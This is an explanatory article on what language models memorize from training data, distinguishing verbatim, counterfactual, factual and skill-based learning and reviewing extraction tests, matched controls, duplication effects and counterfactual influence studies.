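# Verbatim memorization, factual recall and skill: what a language model learns from its training data

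## What can it mean to say that a model learned something from its data?

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text, using a very large collection of documents called the training corpus. People often say that a model "learned" or "memorized" something, and they can mean at least four different things: that it can reproduce a passage word for word, that one particular document changed its behaviour, that it can answer questions about a fact, or that it can carry out a procedure on cases that were not in the corpus. Each of these claims needs its own test. Copyright complaints usually concern wording, privacy complaints concern wording and facts, and worries about dangerous abilities concern facts and procedures.

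### How training works

Before training, software cuts every document into tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage of training, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

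The probability a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. If every token in a ten-token sentence gets a probability of 0.9, the sentence gets about 0.35. At 0.1 per token, the sentence gets one in ten billion. Small improvements at each token therefore compound into a large difference in how likely the model is to produce one exact wording.

*SoK*, a survey of memorization in language models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes two of the later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rated highly. Some of the prompts may come from users, so a model's data can include private conversations as well as web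 pages and books.

A prompt is the text given to a trained model, which extends it one token at a time. In ordinary use, this doesn't change the model's weights. If a user pastes in a document and asks about it, a correct answer shows that the model can read the document, but not whether it had learned the answer from its training data. Researchers call this an open-book test. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights alone. Many commercial products search the web and add what they find to the prompt without showing the user, so users can't always tell which kind of test they are giving.

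A language model's weights don't have enough room to hold a compressed archive of its corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. To measure raw storage, they used random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can do well only by storing what it saw. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can store about 450 megabytes. A corpus of a trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up four terabytes, nearly nine thousand times as much.

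The figure of 3.6 bits per weight varies between models. A similar experiment on random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 for another family of small models. At either capacity, a model cannot store a full copy of its training data, but it could still store perfect copies of selected passages, since 450 megabytes is as much plain text as several hundred novels.

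Every training document adjusts the same weights, so no document is stored at a known place that can be searched. Attempts to find where models store memorized passages have given mixed results. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites one study that traced such passages to the network's feed-forward layers and another that traced them to its attention heads, the components that relate one token to earlier ones. Its own experiments suggest that memory for exact wording is entangled with the model's general language ability. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that the units involved in one memorized passage often contribute to others, so deleting that passage risks damaging them. It also reports that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless the material is repeated.

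Whatever a model retains from its corpus must be somewhere in its weights. Hartmann and colleagues point out that reading all of it directly from the weights would amount to working out everything the model has learned, which nobody can do. Researchers instead prompt the model and study its outputs. These tests tend to underestimate what the model has retained, because a better prompt might have brought out more.

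### One notice, four senses

Suppose that a training corpus contains this invented notice from an invented town:

> The new town clerk of Oderby is Ilse Marn, who was born in Hestrel and whose telephone number is 555-0142. Oderby counts its years from the opening of the mill on 1 March 1712. The town year is the ordinary year minus 1711 for dates from March to December, and minus 1712 for dates in January and February. The fair of 4 May 1950 fell in town year 239.

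A tester gives the trained model the words "Town of Oderby. The new town clerk is" and the model continues with the exact text of the rest of the notice. This is the usual sign of verbatim memorization, which means that the model has stored the passage and gives its exact wording a higher probability than the text's predictability can explain. A model might complete "Town of" with a plausible name without having stored any particular passage, but it is very unlikely to guess 555-0142.

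If the developers train the model again without the notice, changing nothing else, and the new model is clearly worse at predicting the notice, the difference is due to that one document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* and gave a formula for it that compares models trained with and without a document. The result depends on what else is in the corpus. If forty websites had copied the Oderby notice, removing one copy would change very little, even though the model could recite every word.

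A different tester ignores the wording and asks, "Where was the clerk of Oderby born?" A model with factual knowledge answers "Hestrel", and it can also answer when the question is reworded or reversed ("Which town clerk comes from Hestrel?"). Completing "Ilse Marn, born in" is weaker evidence of knowledge. It shows that the model has encoded the fact in a context like the one in which it learned it, but the model may still fail to answer a plain question.

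Finally, a tester asks for the town year of 9 January 2003, a date that does not appear in the notice. The answer is 291, but a model that has only learned from the worked example to subtract 1711 will give 292. A model that gets such dates right across the whole calendar has a skill, a procedure it can apply to cases whose answers were not in its training data.

| Sense | What the model has learned | Question it answers | What would count as evidence |
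|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | The exact wording of the notice | Can the model reproduce this passage? | From the opening words, the model continues the notice exactly, and does so far better than with similar notices it never saw |
| Counterfactual memorization | Whatever this one document added | Would the model behave differently if the notice had not been in the corpus? | Models trained with the notice do better on it than comparable models trained without it |
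| Factual knowledge | Where Marn was born, in any wording | Does the model know this fact? | Correct closed-book answers across different wordings and directions of asking |
| Skill | How to convert a date | Can the model do this for a new case? | Correct town years for many dates absent from the corpus, including dates in January and February |

The phone number belongs in more than one row because it is both a string of digits, which a model gets either exactly right or wrong, and a fact about a person. In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) give the example of an invented John Smith, whose number appears in a training sentence. A model then produces a new sentence about having called Smith the day before, and includes the right number. A test that looks for copied sentences would miss this, even though the model has revealed the number.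 They classify such cases as "entity-level" memorization, in which the model keeps the link between a name and a number but not the sentence that contained them.

The calendar rule is also hard to classify, because a model could hold it in two ways. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish an algorithm memorized as a description, whose steps the model can state, from one memorized as behaviour, which the model executes on an input. They found no research on whether a model that learns an algorithm from worked examples can then describe it. A model that recites Oderby's rule perfectly has shown that it remembers the wording and perhaps that it knows a fact, but it shows a skill only when it converts dates. Even then, it may be recalling the rule and applying subtraction, which it learned from millions of other documents. In that case, it learned two numbers and a condition about months from the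 notice, and the arithmetic from the rest of the corpus.

### Content and cause

Wording, facts and procedures are kinds of content that a model can have or lack. Counterfactual memorization concerns the cause of a model having any of the three. If the notice had never been in the corpus, would the model still recite it, answer "Hestrel" or get the January date right?

A model can learn two facts from its data but depend on a particular document for only one of them. Suppose a dozen local histories explain the Oderby calendar, but only the notice gives Marn's birthplace. Without the notice, the model would still learn about the calendar but not the birthplace.

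Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicts the tokens of the document, so their test is closest to the question about wording. Hartmann and colleagues suggest extending it to facts. The experimenter removes every occurrence of a fact from the corpus, rather than a single document, and checks whether a model trained on the rest can still state it. If it can, it must have inferred the fact from other information. The same experiment could be done with a procedure, though the experimenter would have to decide what to remove: the statement of the rule, the worked examples, or every text in which someone converts a date.

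Unlike this experiment, a correct answer alone cannot show whether the model memorized the birthplace. The model may have guessed "Hestrel" correctly, or inferred it from one document that says Oderby's clerk was born in the village with the eight-sided church and another that places that church in Hestrel. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point with a student whose university a model can deduce from the university of the student's professor. They add that guessing and inference are much less plausible for long passages or arbitrary strings such as social security numbers.

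So "the model learned this from its data" doesn't specify what the model learned or how much of the data the speaker means. The cause may be one document, every mention of a fact, or a broad body of text in which no single part mattered much. If someone deletes the Oderby notice to protect Marn's privacy and the model still gives the birthplace, they haven't necessarily made a mistake in the deletion.

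### Where the distinctions come from

Part of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of human memory. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for events in one's own life, from semantic memory, for general knowledge. Remembering a conference in Budapest is episodic, and knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic. Zhang and colleagues say their intuition came from this distinction. They wanted language models to acquire general knowledge without retaining the particulars of single documents, and they designed counterfactual memorization to detect those particulars.

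Tulving's semantic memory included "rules and algorithms for the manipulation of symbols", which would cover Oderby's calendar. The taxonomy that later became standard, described in *Memory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017), groups episodic and semantic memory together as declarative memory. It classes skills separately as procedural memory, with riding a bicycle as the usual example. Philosophers make a related distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something.

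The analogy should not carry much weight. Tulving's later account of episodic memory, in *Episodic Memory* (2002), requires a sense of self and a conscious re-experiencing of the past, and none of the tests in the table measures either. The notice can strongly affect a model without the model having any record of encountering it. Even in people, the boundary between episodic and semantic memory is less clear than textbooks suggest. Some patients with brain damage lose one kind of memory and largely keep the other. But Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, scanned 40 people as they recalled pairings of logos and brand names, some known from everyday life and some learned shortly before. In the brain networks chosen in advance, the data favoured no difference between the two kinds of successful recall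 by a factor of about 13. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, sensibly uses the psychological terms as vocabulary, not as a theory of how the models work.

The separation of wording, facts and procedures follows Hartmann and colleagues more directly. Their taxonomy has six categories: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, properties of the training distribution (such as the share of documents by women), and alignment goals, which are the standards of conduct that developers instil in the later stages of training. Skill, as defined in the table, leaves out the ideas in their third category, such as the plot of a novel or the practice of reinforcing concrete with steel, but includes procedures of any difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues include only simple algorithms, because they define memorization roughly as learning that involves little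 generalization. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear line between memorization and generalization.

They also hold that a model which memorizes a passage stating a fact has thereby memorized the fact, if only in a "low-level representation". That is reasonable if a fact counts as memorized whenever the words for it are stored, but much less so if knowing a fact means being able to answer questions about it. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented documents built for such experiments, tests verbatim memorization by having the model continue a passage, and tests factual memorization separately by asking questions about what the passage said.

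Other surveys divide the field differently. Xiong and colleagues sort definitions of memorization under four headings:

- exact, where the output matches the training text word for word
- approximate, where it comes close by some measure of similarity
- prompt-based, which concerns what someone can get out of the model and with what prompt
- influence-based, which is where counterfactual memorization belongs

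Three of these concern reproduced text, and they differ in how close the match must be or in how the tester obtains it. Only the influence-based heading concerns a cause. Facts and skills have no heading of their own. The scheme is adequate for investigating leaked passages, but it has no definition that applies to whether a model can convert dates.

Satvaty and colleagues come closer, with a scale of detail that runs from exact text through approximate text and linked entities to "content", which includes facts restated in new words. They treat counterfactual memorization separately and call its relation to the types on their scale unexplored. The separation makes sense because counterfactual memorization measures cause, which can be done at any point on the scale. Procedures remain the least settled part. Xiong and colleagues observe that most research has examined whether a model can reproduce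 a given training example, and they suggest that the field may now need to define what it means to memorize a pattern of reasoning.

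## When does repeating a passage show that the model memorized it?

The usual test for verbatim memorization uses a passage known to be in the training corpus. The tester prompts the model with the first part of the passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the exact wording of the rest (the suffix). Researchers often make each part 50 tokens long, or about 37 English words.

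The tester also has to decide how the model picks each token. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the output is the same on every run and the result is a yes or no.

That result hides how probable the suffix was. This is again the product of the token probabilities, now with the prefix already in place:

> P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

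If each of the suffix's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always produces the exact suffix, because no other token can be more probable. Many commercial systems sample instead, picking each token at random according to its probability. A model that samples produces this suffix only about 0.5% of the time. If each token's probability is 0.99, it does so about 60% of the time.

Users can also try more than once. If p is the chance of getting the suffix in one attempt, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed using this formula to measure how many attempts an extraction would take.

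| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 55% | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 5% | 580 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | practically zero | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Instead of making all these attempts, testers can run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the calculated probabilities matched the observed frequencies.

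Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model is able to reproduce. Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion weights, ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 steps of one passage's suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing it. That many attempts would be practical for someone looking for a credit card number, because they can check each candidate elsewhere.

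### Why a match proves little

A model may produce a passage without having memorized it. Any competent model can continue a list of consecutive numbers or finish a stock phrase, and a guess is more likely to be exactly right when the continuation is shorter.

A model can also repeat a passage it hasn't memorized if the prompt contains that passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with a public training corpus, to repeat a text word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after that data ended.

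Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem in a published method. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed searching by computer for any prompt, even gibberish, that makes a model produce a target text, and counting the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a looser criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues got the method to succeed with Llama 2 13B on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", but also on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The prompt for the newer remark was only one token shorter than the remark and reused some of its words. A version of the method that penalized such overlap might have rejected that prompt, but the original has no such penalty, so success under it isn't enough to show memorization.

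The question is harder when a model completes a long passage from an ordinary prefix, although the exact passage was never in its corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) produced many such cases in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. In experiments of this kind, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

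Near-duplicates left in the corpus explain most of these completions. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a small random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, with small differences that had protected them from deletion. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1%, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a different model, reports that many of the documents the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which suggests how much duplicated text there is.

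Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on such copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete an original that had never appeared intact in its training data.

Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence against extraction tests. They argue that a model that has seen a near-duplicate of a passage has seen its content, so completing the passage still reflects memorization. This is right about most of the surviving passages, but the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues themselves call many of these passages de facto members of the training set, and they mainly criticize deciding what was in a corpus by searching for exact runs of tokens.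 Under either definition, Liu and colleagues' result matters to a developer who has promised to remove a text, because deleting the exact copies may not stop the model from reproducing it.

### Matched comparison

A tester needs to know how probable the suffix would have been if the model had never seen the passage. Cooper and colleagues estimate this by running the same test on controls, which are similar passages that the model could not have memorized. The controls should come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length, but date from after the training data ended. If the model reproduces the controls just as easily, the prompt or the text's predictability is enough to explain the match.

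Their procedure, a conformal test, turns this comparison into a rule with a known error rate:

1. Choose the passages to test and draw N controls in the same way.
2. Fix the model, the prompts, the method of decoding and the score, which is usually the probability of the suffix. Also choose α, the highest acceptable rate of false positives.
3. Score the controls and the passages under test.
4. For each passage, calculate p̂ = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
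5. Claim that the model memorized the passage if p̂ is no greater than α.

Suppose a tester has 99 notices about new clerks in other towns, all published after the model's training. If two score at least as high as the Oderby notice, p̂ is (1 + 2) / 100, or 3%. The tester can claim memorization if α is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

The reasoning behind p̂ is that if the model had never seen the Oderby notice, the notice would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by score, so it would have a 3% chance of ranking in the top three. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the notice and the controls are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. Ties count against the claim of memorization.

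Equivalently, the passage must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, K is 5, so the passage has to beat the fifth-highest control, and the test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5/5001. If α is smaller than 1/(N + 1), K is zero and no score is high enough, so a tester who wants an α that small needs more controls.

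An instruction to repeat a text no longer distorts the test, because it raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the training passages, and so raises the threshold too.

The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a 0.1% false-positive rate should expect about five false claims of memorization. It also depends on the controls. If they are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many passages. The threshold will be too high if some controls contain old text that the model did see, and the test will then miss some memorized passages.

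Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 exactly. With greedy decoding, it did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. The control rate is the false-positive floor, so predictability could explain about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54), though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

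With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, compared with 0.04% of the control passages. The 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain older text. Long matches are much rarer than short ones, but they are much better evidence of memorization.

Greedy decoding gives only two possible scores, so Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact probabilities. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they counted a 10-token suffix as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95. The threshold for a 50-token suffix was only about nine in a million, because hardly any unseen text reached it. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they estimated that the model had memorized 1.06% of the passages by the 10-token test and 2.64% by the 50-token test.

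Although the controls were selected by date, twelve of the 5,000 contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of those were near the top of the ranking. At the strictest setting, where a training passage had to rank above every control to count as memorized, removing the twelve raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Whole books

When the question concerns one particular work, as in a copyright case, there is no population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with a newer book by the same author. They moved a window along each book and scored every 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it. Before setting the threshold, they removed passages in the newer book that quoted earlier text, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven"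 in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The threshold for the older book was the highest remaining score in the newer one, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Newer book for comparison | Threshold for Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the text above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
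| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | practically none (one window) |

A very small probability for a whole passage can still be evidence of memorization, because it is the product of the probabilities of all the passage's tokens. No 50-token stretch of new prose in *Sunrise on the Reaping* had a probability above 10⁻²⁷, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.29 per token. A passage from *The Hunger Games* with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is therefore at least ten million times as probable as any comparable stretch of that new prose.

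These thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate, and each depends on a single newer book, whose style may make it less predictable than the older one. As a partial check, each threshold can be raised by a factor of 100,000. The method then still flags 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The result for *Killer Instinct* is also reassuring, because it shows that the method does not flag every book in the training data.

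Much of this memorized text would never appear in practice. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts, a user could extract about 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that both exceed the threshold and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts. This distinction seems sensible because a model can store much text that its users are unlikely to see.

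### When the test finds nothing

A passage that fails the test may still be memorized. α limits how often the test flags unseen text, but nothing limits how often it misses memorized text. The model may need a different prompt to reproduce the passage, or greedy decoding may fail, as it did on the passage that Pythia 12B got wrong at the 37th token. The test can also miss a common phrase that the model stored from thousands of copies. If the model would have predicted the phrase without memorizing it, the phrase's score won't stand out from those of the controls.

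Whether a test detects memorization also depends on what it measures. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on a large English corpus into which they had inserted passages 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number for each passage at random. The passages inserted zero times are close to ideal controls because they were selected by chance alone. One model with 8 billion weights gave Wikipedia passages inserted four times a measurably higher probability than it gave the controls. A test that counted only exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies, so it missed that the model had retained something from passages inserted four times.

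### Recited, reconstructed and recollected

Passages that a model reproduces can have quite different histories. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the training passages that the Pythia models could complete, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens each, into three groups:

- **Recited** passages occur many times in the corpus, with a cut-off of six copies. Typical examples are religious texts, software licences and the standard wording of web pages.
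- **Reconstructed** passages follow a template that either repeats or counts upwards, so the model can fill in the rest. It could do this even if the passage had never been in its corpus.
- **Recollected** passages are those that remain, with few copies and no obvious template.

Only the recited and recollected passages are plausible cases of verbatim memorization as defined here, because a model can reproduce the reconstructed ones by continuing a predictable pattern. Recited passages were the majority in models of every size, but the recollected share grew fastest, from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction barely increased with size, which suggests that even small models can continue a simple pattern. The recollected share also rose during most of the largest model's training.

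If models recollect text they have seen only a few times, removing duplicates won't be enough to prevent memorization. In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier doubt that models do this. They trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into the three groups using the Pythia models' attention weights, which show how strongly a model relates each token to earlier ones. If the groups involved different mechanisms, the networks should have told them apart, but they often confused recollected passages with the others. One supposedly recollected passage was a list of software components with nearly identical names, which a model could continue by copying the pattern.

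Dentan and colleagues propose two groups instead. "Guess" covers passages whose suffix largely follows from the prefix, because it either continues a template or repeats much of the prefix's wording, and "recall" covers the rest. With non-memorized passages counted as a further category, their networks scored 89.0% on the hardest category of this scheme, against 64.7% for the older one. Some of the gain comes from having fewer categories, though the newer scheme stayed ahead after they adjusted for this. They also chose it from 54 candidates because it fitted the attention weights best, so a good fit is to be expected. Their evidence that many "recollected" passages are actually guesses or near-duplicates is fairly convincing. It is weaker evidence that no model ever memorizes a passage from a few exposures, since two memories could form in different ways and still have similar attention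 weights.

### What makes a passage more likely to come out

The link between duplication and verbatim output was already well established in 2022. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, describes two findings from that year. Lee and colleagues reported that deleting repeated passages from a corpus cut verbatim output about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Duplication lowers counterfactual memorization, however, because the other copies remain when one is removed.

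These correlations are hard to interpret because text that people copy often may also be easy to predict. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorization, but lists predictability, near-duplicates and the position of the prompt as possible confounders. The random insertions of Wei and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty, and they confirm that more copies lead to more memorization. With the same number of copies, however, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized the inserted text less well than models trained on 100 billion. Timing also mattered. Models trained on the passages only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter memorized more than models trained on them throughout.

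Counts of exact copies also leave out partial repetition. *Merlin* cites a 2024 estimate that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that eight-token sequences from suffixes a Pythia model had memorized appeared elsewhere in its fine-tuning data much more often than eight-token sequences from comparable suffixes it had not memorized.

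Larger models memorize more, and better guessing is only part of the reason. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than one with 1 billion. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 against the same controls. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they estimated that the model with 7 billion weights had memorized 2.74% of the Wikipedia passages, the one with 13 billion 3.68%, and the one with 32 billion 3.70%. The two larger models are indistinguishable at that rate, but at a looser rate of 10% the estimates rise with model size, from 15.78% to 19.82% to 23.22%.

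A longer prompt usually helps a model recall a passage, because it gives the model more of the context in which it learned the passage. Wei and colleagues tested this with biographies that they had inserted 16 times in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included the fullest surrounding text, but did much worse when given only the person's name. The position of the prefix also matters. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models, cites earlier work in which recall was strongest when the prefix came at the start of the model's input and weakened as the prefix appeared later.

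The Apertus models are an exception to most of these patterns. Their developers trained them with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage as an unbroken sequence. In tests on inserted book passages, the Apertus team found no verbatim memorization with up to 128 exposures and prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. However, the damaged copies that Liu and colleagues made suggest that a model trained this way may still be able to piece together a text if the corpus contains many versions of it with gaps in different places.

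## How much did one document change the model?

A matched comparison can show that a model memorized a passage, but not which document the model learned it from. To find out, an experimenter has to compare models trained on the document with models that weren't.

Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as the difference between two averages:

> mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

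Performance here means per-token accuracy, the fraction of the document's tokens that the model's top choice gets right when it is given the true text up to that point. If models trained with the Oderby notice get 90% of its tokens right, and models trained without it get 30%, the score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The models trained without the notice can still get 30% because they learn common words and official phrasing from the rest of the corpus.

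The formula adapts one from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which is about classifiers, programs that assign labels to examples such as photographs. Feldman says a classifier has memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example, but probably wouldn't after training on the same data without that example.

Applying this directly to a language model would mean training two models on data that differs by one document. But chance differences between two training runs can be much larger than the effect of one document among millions. Every document would also need its own pair of models. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by training 400 models, each on a random 25% of the same 2,097,152 documents. About 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could compute a score for every document from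 the same 400 models.

They did this for three datasets (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia entries), using models with about 112 million weights. To check that 400 models were enough, they compared the document rankings produced by separate groups of models, and found that rankings from groups of 96 already agreed closely.

Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, lists, pages in several languages and passages in capital letters. In the news dataset, an announcement entirely in capitals scored 0.65 and a recipe for pork and vegetable soup scored 0.58. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, which is typical of articles about particular events. Two notices about stock options, which shared a template and differed mainly in the company, dates and prices, each scored about 0.04.

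Texts that are very hard to predict also had low scores, because models failed to learn them even when trained on them. Documents of medium difficulty had the highest scores, because models could learn them but predicted them badly without training on them.

### Why copies lower the score

About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the dataset. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). Extraction tests show the opposite pattern.

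The sampling explains much of this. Suppose ten documents in the dataset contain the Oderby notice. If a model's training data lacks one particular copy, it still has a 25% chance of including each of the other nine. The probability that it lacks all nine is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, so about 92.5% of the models "trained without" this copy were still trained on at least one other.

If a single copy raises accuracy from 30% to 90% and further copies add nothing, the score with n copies is 0.60 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹.

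| Copies in the dataset | Chance that a model without this copy saw another | Score for this copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 92.5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.003 |

Real models usually learn more from extra copies, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, a text can score near zero even when the model has memorized it perfectly.

The two averages are more informative than their difference. If both are low, the models never learned the document. If both are high, either the text is predictable or the models learned it from other copies. The experimenter has to remove every copy to find out which.

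Scores also depend on the fraction of the dataset each model is trained on. If that fraction were half instead of a quarter, a model trained without one of the ten copies would have a 99.8% chance of being trained on at least one of the others. Scores from experiments with different sampling rates are therefore not directly comparable.

To measure the effect of a text rather than of one copy, researchers should add or remove all its copies together. Wei and colleagues did this by training two versions of each of their main models, a standard one and one with inserted passages. They first deleted 7,540 documents in the original corpus that matched the passages, so the standard models had no copies to learn from.

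### Facts, skills and other texts

The formula also works with measures other than per-token accuracy. Performance could be the share of differently worded questions about Ilse Marn's birthplace that a model answers correctly. If models trained with the notice answer 70% correctly and models trained without it answer 10%, the score is again 0.60, but it now means that the notice taught a fact. If performance is the share of new dates that a model correctly converts to town years, the same subtraction tests whether the notice taught a skill.

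One document can score high on one measure and near zero on another. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted included questions and answers from standard tests, such as PopQA, which asks about facts, and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Inserting a question even once improved accuracy on that question in both tests. But the models generally did no better than the standard models on other questions from the same tests, although they improved slightly on PopQA. Accuracy on other questions fell on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to.

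The inserted questions had therefore taught the models some answers but little about how to do the tests. This doesn't show that such questions can never teach a skill. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples during pre-training may be too few.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of one document on a model's performance on a different one. They call this counterfactual influence:

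> infl(x ⇒ x′) = average performance on x′ of models trained with x − average performance on x′ of models trained without x

Counterfactual memorization is the special case in which x and x′ are the same document. Zhang and colleagues estimated influence by testing their models on news articles held back from training. The strongest effects came from near-copies. One training article had an influence of 0.38 on a held-back article that had the same text but a web address beginning with "http" instead of "https". The influence was 0.12 between two websites' versions of a report about Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.04 between two reports about a turkey recall. For most held-back articles, no single training article had a noticeable influence.

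A document can be strongly memorized and still have little influence on anything else. Training documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence than those with somewhat lower scores, perhaps because many were low-quality text that didn't help predict other articles. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would show influence between documents that share information but no wording, but their models were too small to test this.

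### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

The experiments on the three datasets required 1,200 models. That is feasible when each model has 112 million weights, but training a large commercial model even once is extremely expensive. Several cheaper methods exist, though most measure something slightly different.

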